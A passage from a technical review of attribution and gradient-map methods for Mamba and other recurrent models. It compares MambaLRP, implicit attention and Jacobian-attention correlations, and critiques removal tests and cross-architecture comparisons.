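The total therefore doubles. This distorts rankings as well as totals, because residual connections let some relevance bypass the gates. Relevance that passes through three gates grows eightfold, while relevance that takes the residual path around all three stays the same. The fix treats half of the product as a constant:

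$$y=0.5\,(z_A z_B)+0.5\,[z_A z_B]_{\text{cst}}.$$

If both factors equal 3, each now gets 4.5 of the 9 units of output, instead of 9 each.

MambaLRP also holds the scale factors of the normalisation layers constant, a rule that earlier work introduced for transformers. After these changes, the method only requires computing gradient × input on the modified model. On Mamba-130M without specialised GPU code, this took 0.43 seconds per text, compared with 0.76 for ordinary gradient × input and 22.8 for integrated gradients with 30 steps. For Mamba-130M and the image model Vim-S, the scores added up to nearly the model's output. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues attribute the remainder to bias terms, which the method does not assign to any token.

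### Faithfulness scores on language and image models

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba models of three sizes on four text-classification tasks and used a pretrained Vim-S for images. The table gives $\Delta A$ for film reviews, short medical biographies and ImageNet photographs:

| Method | Reviews, 1.4B | Reviews, 2.8B | Biographies, 130M | Biographies, 2.8B | ImageNet, Vim-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
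| Random ranking | −0.106 | 0.007 | 0.044 | −0.037 | −0.001 |
| Gradient × input | −0.106 | −0.043 | 0.200 | −1.434 | −0.018 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.383 | −0.675 | 1.661 | −1.908 | 0.209 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.216 | 0.322 | 1.296 | 1.937 | 1.217 |
| Rollout of implicit attention | 0.431 | 0.452 | 2.228 | 2.241 | 2.427 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.626 | 0.341 | 3.126 | 5.326 | 2.676 |
| LRP with only the normalisation rule | 0.961 | 0.820 | 2.217 | 5.305 | 2.548 |
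| MambaLRP | 1.248 | 1.157 | 3.906 | 7.083 | 4.715 |

MambaLRP had the highest score in all 13 combinations of model and dataset. Gradient × input scored below zero in 10 of them. SmoothGrad did well with the smallest language model on all four tasks but scored below zero with both larger ones. SmoothGrad's noise level was the same throughout, which may not have suited the larger models. Integrated gradients always scored above zero, but usually below the methods that use implicit attention.

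To find out which fix mattered most, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues left them out one at a time. They also tried a different treatment of the gate, holding $z_B$ constant so that all relevance goes to the recurrence:

| Version | Film reviews | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All fixes | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the SiLU fix | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without the gate fix | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| With $z_B$ held constant | 1.577 | 3.592 |
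| Without the recurrence fix | 0.577 | 0.144 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from holding the recurrence's parameters constant. At the gate, holding $z_B$ constant restores conservation but scored lower than leaving the doubling in place. Conservation alone therefore can't explain why MambaLRP does well, and it also matters which token gets the credit.

LRP with only the normalisation rule scored 2.548 on ImageNet, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.144 scored by MambaLRP without its recurrence fix. The simpler method presumably doesn't differentiate through the recurrence's parameters in the ordinary way, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues give only its rules for linear, convolution and normalisation layers. The gap between its score and that of gradient × input therefore doesn't show how much normalisation contributes.

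For Vim-S, MambaLRP also used a noise-reducing rule in the convolution layers. Where to apply the rule was chosen by comparing faithfulness scores for eight combinations, which could favour MambaLRP over the untuned baselines. But MambaLRP scored 4.684 without the rule, so this tuning explains almost none of its lead.

They then used MambaLRP to check whether a 2.8-billion-parameter model finds the right evidence in a long text. In one example, the passkey was 6300, but an unrelated sentence also mentioned "room 6300". The model gave the correct number, but the map highlighted the room number instead of the passkey. They interpreted this as a correct answer based on the wrong evidence. This interpretation assumes the map is right, and masking each number in turn would test that directly.

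### What the scores imply for absolute gradients

A gradient interaction map measures sensitivity, so its entries need not add up to the output, and breaking conservation is not an error. But the map uses the same derivatives, and each of the three components affects it differently.

The gate affects a single-layer map less than it affects gradient × input through a whole network. Since $z_B$ depends only on the output token, its derivative appears only on the map's diagonal. For every other input token, the gate only scales the output features by the gate's computed values. A map taken before the gate avoids both effects.

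SiLU can make a feature disappear from the map because its slope is zero near $x=-1.28$. Its output there is −0.28, so a feature at that point still contributes to the result, but a small change in it has almost no effect. If the sigmoid were held constant, the slope there would be 0.22.

The main concern is the recurrence, where the ablation suggests that including the derivatives of the decays and of the read and write strengths makes a ranking much worse at predicting the effect of masking. This is plausible because those derivatives describe how the layer responds to a very small change, and masking a token is a large one. An analyst who wants a map that predicts the effect of masking should therefore also try the fixed-weight gradient, which omits these derivatives.

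This evidence is indirect because the ablation concerns signed scores that pass through an entire network, where errors can build up from block to block, while the map covers one layer. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' baselines also omit the absolute gradient, which can behave very differently from gradient × input. On BERT, for example, the absolute gradient found nearly all the planted tokens that gradient × input missed.

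A removal test for the map itself could use the head's output instead of a class score. For each output token, the analyst would rank the input tokens by that token's row of the map, replace their vectors in that order and measure how much the head's output changes. With ten steps in ranked order and ten in reverse, one DeiT-sized image needs $197\times20=3{,}940$ short forward calculations per head. Running the same test with the full gradient, the fixed-weight gradient, implicit attention and a random order would show which best predicts the layer's response.

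### Removal tests of implicit attention

Researchers have tested implicit attention more thoroughly than gradient maps. Ali and colleagues turned it into heat maps for Vision Mamba in three ways. Raw attention averages the matrices over channels and layers. Rollout averages over channels and then combines the layers as in a transformer. Mamba-Attribution also multiplies each layer's averaged matrix by the gradient of the class score with respect to the block's output, which makes the map depend on the class, and then sets negative entries to zero. Each heat map comes from the classification token's row.

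Zimerman and colleagues used the same three methods with their larger matrix, which adds the convolution, activation and gate to the recurrence. Both groups masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs and measured the area under the accuracy curve, in percent. The transformer columns give the corresponding attention-based methods on a transformer of similar size:

| Method | Top first: recurrence only | Top first: larger matrix | Top first: transformer | Bottom first: recurrence only | Bottom first: larger matrix | Bottom first: transformer |
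|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 17.3 | 13.3 | 20.7 | 34.0 | 47.7 | 40.8 |
| Rollout | 18.8 | 12.8 | 20.6 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 43.5 |
| Attribution | 16.6 | 11.4 | 15.4 | 39.6 | 51.3 | 48.1 |

A better map gives a lower score when the top-ranked pixels are removed first and a higher score when the bottom-ranked pixels are. The larger matrix did better than the recurrence alone in all six comparisons. For the attribution method, it widened the gap between the two removal orders from 23 to 40 points.

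Ali and colleagues warn against using such results to call one architecture more explainable than another. With their matrix, Mamba tended to have lower accuracy than the transformer in both orders, possibly, they suggest, because it is more sensitive to blacked-out patches. But the larger matrix raised the bottom-first results above the transformer's without any change to the model, so at least part of the earlier shortfall came from the map rather than from the model.

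#### Segmentation and the parts of the layer

Both groups also compared the heat maps with hand-drawn outlines of the main object. The usual measure is the mean intersection over union: the area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the area that they cover together, averaged over object and background. The scores, in percent, were:

| Method | Recurrence only | Larger matrix | Transformer |
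|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 45.1 | 47.3 | 36.9 |
| Rollout | 51.5 | 58.5 | 47.9 |
| Attribution | 54.2 | 62.5 | 60.6 |

Zimerman and colleagues then removed parts of their matrix. The attribution score fell from 62.5 to 62.4 without the SiLU activation, 55.8 without the gate and 50.6 without the convolution. The recurrence alone scored 53.2, so adding the gate without the convolution was worse than adding neither. SiLU also made little difference in the MambaLRP ablation.

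Segmentation measures plausibility more than faithfulness, and the two can conflict. In one of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' photographs, MambaLRP highlighted a Chinese watermark that they believe influenced the prediction. If they are right, a faithful map should highlight the watermark, but that would lower its segmentation score. This may be one reason the methods rank differently across tests. MambaLRP beat Mamba-Attribution on deletion, but in Ali and colleagues' segmentation test, an LRP method that they credit to Rezaei Jafari and colleagues scored 50.0, against 54.2 for their own method.

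Ali and colleagues also tried taking absolute values in Mamba-Attribution, which lowered its segmentation score from 54.2 to 48.2. Absolute values mix evidence for a class with evidence against it, so setting negative entries to zero works better here. This fix doesn't apply to an interaction map, because the signs of a head's features have no fixed relation to any class.

#### Text models, RWKV and Griffin

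For text, researchers replace words with an "unknown" placeholder. Ali and colleagues tested Mamba without fine-tuning on ARC-Easy, a set of school-level science questions. The activation score measures how quickly the output recovers as the top-ranked tokens return, and the pruning score measures how far the logits move as the bottom-ranked tokens disappear:

| Map and model | Activation (higher is better) | Pruning (lower is better) |
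|---|---|---|
| Recurrence only, Mamba 1.3B | 0.915 | 1.765 |
| Larger matrix, Mamba 1.3B | 0.934 | 1.588 |
| Transformer attribution, Pythia 1.4B | 0.909 | 1.832 |
| Recurrence only, Mamba 2.8B | 0.918 | 1.239 |
| Larger matrix, Mamba 2.8B | 0.939 | 1.082 |
| Transformer attribution, Pythia 2.8B | 0.920 | 1.255 |

The larger matrix again did better, by about 2% in activation and 10–13% in pruning. The transformer figures are only for context because the models differ.

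There is less evidence for other recurrent layers. Zimerman and colleagues ran removal tests on RWKV using film reviews and got results comparable to those for Mamba and BERT. Including the gate again helped. For Griffin, they show pictures of the implicit matrices but report no removal or segmentation scores, so we can't tell from these experiments whether their formula is as useful there.

### Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and newer image models

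Ali and colleagues also applied their method to Mamba-2 on ARC-Easy. The 130-million-parameter model had an activation score of 0.872 and a pruning score of 2.456, while the 790-million-parameter model had 0.885 and 2.103. These scores are worse than those for the larger Mamba models, a gap Ali and colleagues attribute to the Mamba-2 models' smaller size. They give no Mamba-2 scores for gradients or random rankings, so it is unclear whether implicit attention is better than either on these models.

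A newer comparison does include a gradient method. Kakati and Puhan tested their attribution method, MambaLIFT, on two sizes of VMamba, an image model with selective recurrences. They chose its settings on one set of images and measured faithfulness on a separate set. When they replaced pixels with the mean colour, MambaLIFT scored significantly higher than MambaLRP on both models. It also beat integrated gradients, even though they matched that method's reference inputs.

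MambaLIFT conserves relevance almost exactly, but Kakati and Puhan point out that conservation doesn't ensure the scores predict how changing the input will affect the output. In the gate example above, MambaLRP gives each factor 4.5 units, but setting either one to zero lowers the output by all 9. A method can also conserve relevance perfectly without revealing anything about the model, for example by splitting the output equally among all tokens.

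*DeltaTrace* provides signed attribution rules for both the attention and recurrent layers of hybrids with Gated DeltaNet. Like MambaLRP and MambaLIFT, it attributes a model's output rather than mapping one layer. An absolute gradient map of a single Gated DeltaNet layer would therefore need its own removal test, even if such a method performed well.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The main objection to removal tests is that they give the model inputs unlike those in its training data, such as photographs with half their patches blanked out or reviews with fifty placeholders. When the output falls, the model may have lost information it needed, or the drop may just be due to the unfamiliar input.

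The usual reply is that the test is the same for every map. If a map does no better than a random ranking with equally many masked tokens, the damage is not specific to the tokens it picked. Subtracting the results for the two removal orders makes a similar correction. If masking a token lowered the logit by an extra 1 whatever the token contained, both curves would fall by the same extra amount at each step, and $\Delta A$ wouldn't change. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues adopted this combined score from Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, who recommended it in 2024 to reduce the effect of unrealistic inputs.

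The correction is incomplete because the damage can also depend on the pattern of masking. One map may remove a solid block of patches while another removes scattered patches, and a model could react differently to the two patterns. Any advantage of the first map would then partly reflect the arrangement of the masked patches.

The results also depend on what replaces the removed patches. A value of zero means black in a raw image but the average colour in a normalised one. Ali and colleagues suggest blurring patches instead, which removes detail without adding sharp edges. If the methods rank the same with black, average-coloured and blurred patches, the ranking probably doesn't depend on how the model reacts to one kind of replacement. The replacement can also favour a particular method. Integrated gradients with a black baseline measures the change from black, so it has an advantage in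 a test that blacks out pixels.

An analyst could also fine-tune the model on randomly masked inputs, so that gaps are no longer unusual. But the test would then apply to the fine-tuned model, which may rely on different tokens from the original. For a single layer, it is easier to use replacement vectors from other images, as in the earlier test for forgetting. Each vector is realistic by itself, although the combination may not be.

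### Deleting and masking in a recurrent layer

With recurrent layers, it also matters whether a test masks a token or deletes it. Masking replaces the token with something else, so the sequence keeps its length, while deletion shortens the sequence and moves every later token one step closer to the earlier ones. The tests above all use masking.

The difference can hide a contribution completely. The recurrence from the first section keeps half of its state at each step. With inputs 4, 2 and 1, the final state is 3, and each token contributes 1. If a zero replaces the second token, the state goes from 4 to 2 and then to $0.5\times2+1=2$, so the output falls by 1, which is the token's contribution. If the analyst deletes the token instead, the state goes from 4 straight to $0.5\times4+1=3$, and the output doesn't change. Deletion removes the second token's contribution of 1, but it also means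 the first token is halved once instead of twice, which raises that token's contribution from 1 to 2.

Deletion also changes which tokens are neighbours. Mamba's short convolution mixes each token with a few before it, so removing one token changes the mixture at the next few positions. When a model reads an image row by row in a 14 × 14 grid, a patch and the one directly below it are 14 steps apart. Deleting a patch between them reduces the distance to 13, a spacing for vertical neighbours that did not occur in training. An LSTM recomputes all its later gates whether a token is deleted or changed, but only deletion removes a step.

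Masking can also distort the results, because in a selective recurrence the placeholder determines its own decay and may erase part of the memory. In the earlier example with the inputs 2, 0 and −1, the zero contributed nothing but still halved what remained of the first token. An early token can therefore seem unimportant in an insertion test because the placeholders after it erase its signal. If each placeholder keeps 95% of the state, less than 1% of the token's signal survives 100 of them, even if the original words would have preserved far more.

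In Mamba, setting the step size to zero at the chosen position removes both effects. The decay is then $\exp(0)=1$ and the write strength is zero, so the state passes through unchanged and all other tokens keep their positions. The convolution needs separate masking because it has already copied part of the token into the following positions. Comparing the result with that of ordinary masking shows how much of the change comes from the placeholder's effect on memory.

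## Comparisons across architectures

To compare architectures, researchers apply the same kind of map to several models, whereas a removal test compares several maps of one model. They attribute any difference between the maps to the models, which works only if the map measures the same thing in each model. Ren and colleagues used the gradient interaction map for such a comparison, and other researchers have compared gradients across image models and across language models.

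### Mamba and LSTM replacements in DeiT

Ren and colleagues took pretrained DeiT classifiers in three sizes and replaced their attention with bidirectional Mamba or LSTM heads. They kept the normalisation, residual connections, feed-forward networks and classifier, and trained each replacement to reproduce the output of the attention it replaced.

The replacements work well. After all twelve layers were replaced and the whole model was fine-tuned, the Tiny models reached 73.4% (Mamba) and 73.3% (LSTM) accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 72.2% for DeiT-Tiny. This small gain may be due to their having more parameters (7.7 million, compared with 5.7 million). The Base models reached 80.5% (Mamba) and 79.7% (LSTM), compared with 81.8% for DeiT-Base.

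Ren and colleagues made the maps using Tiny models with every attention layer replaced. In the shallow layers, the maps look fairly dense, cover broad regions and differ between the three architectures. In the deeper layers, they concentrate on a few tokens and look similar in all three. Ren and colleagues conclude that early layers mix information globally, each architecture in its own way, while late layers select a few important tokens. They base this on looking at the maps and report no measurements of how sparse or similar they are.

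An earlier paper by the same team, *Is Attention Required for Transformer Inference?* (2025), described such maps differently. Ren, Collins and colleagues replaced DeiT's attention with LSTMs only. In their maps, the LSTM's layer 0 is strongly diagonal, so each token depends mainly on its neighbours. In layer 7, the LSTM's map is sparse but DeiT's attention "remains dense". The two papers therefore differ on whether the LSTM's early mixing is narrow or broad, and possibly on whether DeiT's late attention is dense or sparse. The training, the choice of layers or the way the maps were averaged could explain the discrepancy. Numerical measures of sparsity for each layer would help to settle it.

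The 2025 maps also show how an architecture can affect the patterns that appear. In layer 0, the classification token depends almost entirely on patches in the top left corner of the image. This token comes first in the sequence, so the forward LSTM gives it no information about the patches. That information has to come from the backward LSTM, where it fades with distance, and the top left patches are the nearest in the sequence.

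### Which layers are easiest to replace

To test whether sparser layers are easier to replace, Ren and colleagues replaced three layers at a time, counting from 0, and trained only the new modules for 50 epochs. The ImageNet accuracies, in percent, were:

| Size and replacement | No layers replaced | Layers 0–2 | Layers 3–5 | Layers 6–8 | Layers 9–11 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, Mamba | 72.2 | 71.5 | 70.8 | 71.3 | 72.2 | 69.5 |
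| Small, Mamba | 79.8 | 79.4 | 79.3 | 78.8 | 79.8 | 78.3 |
| Base, Mamba | 81.8 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 81.1 | 81.8 | 79.7 |
| Tiny, LSTM | 72.2 | 66.9 | 69.0 | 70.1 | 71.1 | 62.7 |
| Small, LSTM | 79.8 | 72.3 | 72.6 | 73.1 | 74.8 | 70.5 |
| Base, LSTM | 81.8 | 73.4 | 74.1 | 74.9 | 76.2 | 73.8 |

Replacing layers 9–11 lowers accuracy the least in every row, and with Mamba it does not lower accuracy at all. For the LSTM, accuracy also rises steadily with the depth of the replaced group in all three sizes.

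Ren and colleagues describe this ordering as consistent across both kinds of replacement, but it doesn't hold for Mamba, where layers 0–2 were the second easiest group to replace at every model size, even though the maps show the densest mixing in the shallow layers. The differences among Mamba's first three groups are at most 0.7 points, and the table gives a single figure for each setting, so they could be noise. The Mamba results support only the narrower claim that the last three layers are the easiest to replace.

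The position of the replaced layers could also explain that, as well as sparsity. An error in layers 0–2 passes through nine frozen layers that never learned to correct it, while an error in layer 11 goes almost straight to the classifier. The Base LSTM results fit this explanation. Replacing all twelve layers gave 73.8%, slightly more than the 73.4% from replacing only the first three, perhaps because the later replacements could adapt to the errors of the earlier ones.

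A replacement also has less to reproduce in the last layer. DeiT's classifier reads only the classification token, so only one of the 197 rows of mixing weights in layer 11 affects the prediction.

Ren and colleagues also controlled sparsity directly with A-ViT, a method that drops tokens from the later layers of an image transformer. They trained A-ViT versions of DeiT and then trained replacements on the same retained tokens. For DeiT-Small with Mamba in layers 9–11, the accuracies were:

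| Share of tokens retained | Attention | Mamba in layers 9–11 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 79.8 | 79.3 |
| 78% | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| 70% | 78.2 | 78.4 |

Both models get worse as the share falls, but the gap closes because the attention model loses 1.6 points while the replacement loses only 0.9. This fits the idea that sparser mixing is easier to imitate, but the same replacement without token dropping scored 79.8 in the previous table and 79.3 here, after a different training procedure. That half-point difference is as large as most of the differences among Mamba's first three groups.

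None of these accuracies depends on a gradient map. The argument that sparse layers are easier to replace is based only on DeiT's own attention and the accuracy of the replacements, so it would hold even if the gradient maps were misleading.

### Token importance and retained tokens

Ren and colleagues also used the interaction map to check whether A-ViT keeps the tokens that matter. They scored each input token by adding up its column of the map:

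$$s_j=\sum_{i=1}^{T}M_{ij}.$$

A token therefore scores high if many output tokens depend on it or a few depend on it strongly. They then ranked the tokens by this score and calculated the area under the precision–recall curve, treating the retained tokens as the correct answers. This area is close to the average precision used in the tests with known answers.

A random ranking scores roughly the share of tokens retained, so the same value can mean different things in different layers. For a layer with 197 tokens, the average precision would be:

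| Tokens retained | Worst possible ranking | Random ranking | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (95%) | 0.84 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 59 (30%) | 0.17 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.90 would be worse than chance in the first case and excellent in the second. A-ViT keeps nearly all tokens in the shallow layers, so the check is informative only in the deeper ones. Ren and colleagues report that in those layers the retained tokens matched the important ones consistently better than a random selection did. They plot the values but don't state them in the text.

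How much this result means depends on which model the map came from, which Ren and colleagues don't specify. Their sparse replacements remove the dropped tokens from the sequence before the recurrence runs and put them back afterwards. In such a model, a dropped token has a gradient of exactly zero, so every retained token with a non-zero gradient ranks above it, and the score would be perfect whatever the mixer had learned. Only if the map comes from a model that still processes all the tokens would a high score mean that A-ViT and the gradients of an independently running mixer pick out the same tokens.

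### Attention scores beside gradient maps

The main weakness of the comparison is still that it uses different measures for different models. Ren and colleagues show attention scores for DeiT but gradients for the replacements, which could create a difference between the maps or hide one. In the 2025 paper, they acknowledged that "direct comparability is imperfect" but took visual similarity as a sign of alignment. Neither paper reports a gradient map of DeiT.

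The problem doesn't affect every part of the finding:

| Comparison | Measures | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow and deep layers of one model | The same | Differences in scale between tokens |
| Mamba and LSTM | The same | Both learned to imitate the same attention layers |
| DeiT and either replacement | Different | The change from attention to gradients |

Even with the same measure, a gradient map can look sparse for a reason unrelated to mixing. The gradients pass through layer normalisation, which divides each token's column of the map by the standard deviation of that token's features. Suppose a mixer averages four tokens equally, and their standard deviations are 0.5, 2, 2 and 2. If the tokens are otherwise alike, their entries in each row are in the ratio 2 : 0.5 : 0.5 : 0.5, so the first token gets 57% of each row and its column looks bright despite the equal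 mixing.

This effect could also make Mamba and LSTM maps resemble each other. Both models learned to produce outputs like DeiT's, so a token with a small standard deviation in one probably has a small one in the other. Both maps would then have a bright column at that token. Attention scores don't include this factor, so it can't explain why DeiT's map has the same column.

Imitation is another reason to expect similar maps. If two smooth functions give nearly the same output for an input and all inputs close to it, their gradients must be similar too. Ren and colleagues report that the replacements imitated the sparser layers with a smaller error, so the gradient maps should be most alike in the deep layers, as the pictures suggest. On this reading, the similarity confirms that the training worked, but it isn't evidence that unrelated architectures arrive at the same mixing on their own.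 Models trained separately from scratch would be a better test of that.

An analyst could compare DeiT and Mamba twice, once using DeiT's attention and Mamba's implicit attention, and once using full gradient maps for both. If the models look similar both times, the similarity doesn't depend on which of these measures is used.

### Receptive fields of vision models

Researchers compare effective receptive fields by applying the same gradient calculation to every architecture, including transformers, so these comparisons don't mix different measures. Papers on new image models often include pictures of these fields, which show how strongly each pixel affects the network's central output.

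*VMamba* (2024), which introduced the image model of the same name, used gradient interaction maps to argue that state-space models can use information from a whole image, as transformers do. The model reads image patches along four routes, by row and by column in both directions. The paper reports that, of the models compared, only the transformers DeiT and HiViT, VMamba and the earlier state-space model Vim have receptive fields that cover the whole image. It describes VMamba's field as more uniform than Vim's and suggests that this may explain VMamba's higher accuracy.

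The paper's accuracy figures give this suggestion little support. On ImageNet, VMamba-T scores 82.6% and Vim-S 80.5%, but DeiT-S, which has a global field, scores only 79.8%. Swin-T is a transformer that restricts attention to small windows, and *MFil-Mamba* (2026) describes Swin-T's field as local. Swin-T still scores 81.3%, more than both DeiT-S and Vim-S. A wide field therefore doesn't guarantee high accuracy, but the figures don't show that a global field is useless, because these models differ in many other ways.

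Later papers described flaws in VMamba's receptive field. *Spatial-Mamba* (2024) computed fields from 50 ImageNet photographs resized to 1024 × 1024 pixels and reported streaks along the rows or columns in both Vim-S and VMamba-T. *MFil-Mamba* calls the pattern in VMamba-T a cross-like artefact. Each paper shows a smoother field for its own model.

The scanning routes can explain the cross simply. On a 14 × 14 grid, a patch seven columns away in the same row is 7 steps away when the model reads by rows. A patch seven columns and seven rows away is $7\times14+7=105$ steps away, whether the model reads by rows or by columns. If each step keeps 95% of the state, 70% of the signal remains after 7 steps and 0.5% after 105. Stacked layers can partly make up for this loss, because one layer can move information along a row and the next along a column. The cross therefore reflects how the model works.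 Calling it an artefact assumes that a smooth field would be better, which the picture can't show.

The claim in *SF-Mamba* (2026) is easier to support. MambaVision, a hybrid image model, reads the patches in one direction only, so its Mamba blocks can't pass information from the lower part of an image back to the centre. *SF-Mamba* computed the field after the convolutions and the first two Mamba blocks, and the lower part was dark except where the convolutions reached. The gradient in the dark area is zero because no path exists, not because the function is locally flat. *SF-Mamba* swaps extra tokens between the ends of the sequence to open a path in the other direction, and the resulting model's field covers both sides.

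Comparing receptive fields before and after training can show which patterns training produced. *Spatial-Mamba* reports that, before training, its model had a larger field than all the others except DeiT-S. After training, Vim-S and VMamba-T also had global fields. Their scanning routes therefore made global fields possible, but the models needed training to develop them.

A receptive field can't replace a single layer's interaction map, because it covers only the central output and mixes the effects of every layer before that output. Its appearance also depends on how the gradients are plotted. *SF-Mamba* squares them, which turns a tenfold difference into a hundredfold one and can make a broad field look narrow.

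### Attention and Jacobian norms in language models

Maiorca and colleagues provide the best numerical evidence that gradients and attention correspond across architectures, but they measure totals for each token over a whole network. For an input token $j$, they computed

$$a_j\propto\sum_h\sum_{i\ge j}A^{(h)}_{ij}\,\big\lVert W_O^{(h)}v^{(h)}_j\big\rVert,\qquad g_j\propto\sum_{i\ge j}\lVert J_{ij}\rVert_F.$$

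The first quantity, $a_j$, is the total attention that token $j$ receives from all positions in every head of every layer, weighted by the norm of the vector the head would write from that token. The second, $g_j$, is the sum over positions $i$ of the norm of $J_{ij}$, the Jacobian of the model's vocabulary scores at position $i$ with respect to the embedding of token $j$. Both are scaled to sum to 1 over the text.

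Attention and gradient values could agree because of position alone, since an early token can affect more outputs than a late one. To control for this, Maiorca and colleagues converted the values to ranks and subtracted the average for each of 50 stretches of the text before computing Spearman's correlation. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the correlation averaged 0.635 over 85 documents. It fell to 0.022 when they paired the attention for one document with the gradients for another, so the agreement depends on the particular text.

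Pascual and colleagues had found much weaker agreement between attention in BERT's last layers and gradients with respect to its input. The two results are compatible because a late head takes in vectors that already combine information from different words, while a total over all layers also includes the early heads, whose input vectors still represent the original words.

Leaving out the value lengths lowered the correlation from 0.635 to 0.534. The lengths may help because they differ between heads. A head with large weight matrices contributes more to the Jacobian, and a plain sum of attention weights doesn't account for this. With fixed attention weights, the length of a token's value doesn't affect its gradient. Weighting each head by the norm of its matrices, without value lengths, would show how much of the improvement comes from differences between heads and how much from differences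 between tokens.

Effects that cancel between heads don't seem to be the main reason the correlation isn't higher. In four trained models, Maiorca and colleagues ranked tokens by the sum of the heads' separate norms and then by the norm of their combined block, and the two rankings had correlations of at least 0.95. The remaining disagreement probably comes from routes through several layers, from the feed-forward networks and from noise in the estimated norms. Maiorca and colleagues derive the link for one attention layer with fixed weights and offer only a heuristic argument for a deep network.

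#### How reproducible the scores are

Maiorca and colleagues also asked whether different models agree about which tokens matter. Across 67 models, one model's attention profile had an average correlation of 0.867 with the average profile of the others. For gradients, they compared only 16 models on 100 documents, using their cheaper score based on the log-probability of the next token:

| Score | Correlation with the other models | With its own family left out | Between two models |
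|---|---|---|---|
| Attention without value lengths | 0.861 | 0.808 | 0.765 |
| Gradient length | 0.772 | 0.677 | 0.630 |
| Gradient × input | 0.657 | 0.580 | 0.477 |

Each row compares the same score across models, so 0.772 is not a correlation between gradients and attention. Most of the 16 models belong to the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, which makes the middle column the fairer test. Pairing different documents gave about 0.03 in every row.

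Gradient length, which measures sensitivity, is more consistent between models than gradient × input, which measures contributions. This favours gradient length if the aim is a stable profile, but it doesn't make it more faithful. Gradient × input might vary more because contributions really differ more between models than sensitivities do, or because it is noisier.

Maiorca and colleagues explain the consistency with a theorem about two smooth models whose vocabulary scores nearly match, both for a text and when any one embedding changes slightly. If each prediction also depends on the token just before it, and dependence on earlier tokens fades with distance, the models' profiles of Jacobian norms must be similar. Among 26 pairs of models with the same tokenizer, pairs with more similar vocabulary scores had more similar gradient profiles, with a correlation of −0.88 between the score gap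 and the profile similarity. This supports the theorem's prediction, but Maiorca and colleagues tested its conditions only at sampled points, so the conditions may not hold everywhere.

### Mamba and RWKV-4 against the attention consensus

If similar predictions are enough to produce similar gradients, models without attention should show the same profile. Maiorca and colleagues estimated Jacobian norms in four Mamba models with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters, two RWKV-4 models with 430 million and 1.5 billion, and, for comparison, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They used 8 random probes and 128 output positions for each of 100 documents, then correlated the estimates with the average attention profile of the 67 models, computed without value lengths.

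| Model | Correlation of its gradients with the attention consensus |
|---|---|
| Four Mamba models | 0.42–0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 |

Maiorca and colleagues plot the RWKV-4 results but give no numbers for them in the text. They say that all the models, including RWKV-4, scored far above two controls, which were a map based on position alone and the same model's gradients for a different document.

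The Mamba models come close to the transformer, so gradients pick out much the same tokens with or without attention. Qwen's figure is the practical yardstick because even a transformer's gradients correlate only moderately with attention. It is lower than the earlier 0.635 partly because this test omits the value lengths and includes artificial texts, such as random strings of DNA letters. The consensus also includes Qwen's own attention, though Qwen is only one of 67 models.

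Maiorca and colleagues call this evidence narrow. They had a single transformer for comparison. They also didn't measure how closely the Mamba and RWKV-4 predictions matched the transformer predictions, so the experiment doesn't test their theorem. Most of the texts in their wider study are in English, and none is longer than 2,048 tokens.

Much of the consensus can be predicted from the text alone, which is a more serious limitation for anyone interested in token mixing. Maiorca and colleagues trained a regression to predict it from properties of the words, such as grammatical role, length, frequency and how predictable each word is. On held-out documents, its predictions correlated at 0.52 with the consensus. That test used English prose and scored whole words, so the figure isn't directly comparable with 0.42–0.47. But a method can evidently reach a similar level without using the internals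 of the model under study. The Mamba result therefore shows that gradients find tokens that language models generally attend to, but not that they reveal what a particular Mamba layer does.

Totals per token also discard the pairs that an interaction map is meant to show. Consider two maps for three tokens read from left to right:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

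The column totals of two gradient interaction maps can correlate perfectly even when the maps disagree about most outputs. For example, consider two maps with three tokens and three outputs, where each output depends on one token. The first output depends on token 1 in both maps. In the first map, the second output depends on token 1 and the third on token 2. In the second map, the second output depends on token 2 and the third on token 1. The columns add up to 2, 1 and 0 in both maps.

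Maiorca and colleagues compared how models distribute attention over heads, grouped by relative depth. The average correlation between models with different architectures was only 0.37, compared with 0.99 for the same model on two halves of the documents. This suggests that two transformers can agree closely on which tokens receive attention in total, even when that attention comes from heads at different depths. The Mamba comparison does not show in which layers Mamba's token dependence arises.

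Using gradients, Maiorca and colleagues found that a prediction's dependence on earlier tokens falls off as a power of the distance, with an exponent of about one half to two thirds, in models with and without attention. With an exponent of one half, a token 400 positions back has half the influence of one 100 positions back. If a layer kept 99% of its state at each step, the influence would instead fall to about 5% over those 300 extra steps. The slower decline is possible because channels decay at different rates, those rates depend on the tokens, and a deep network can pass information between layers. An early token can therefore have almost no weight in one recurrent layer's map and still affect the model's prediction.
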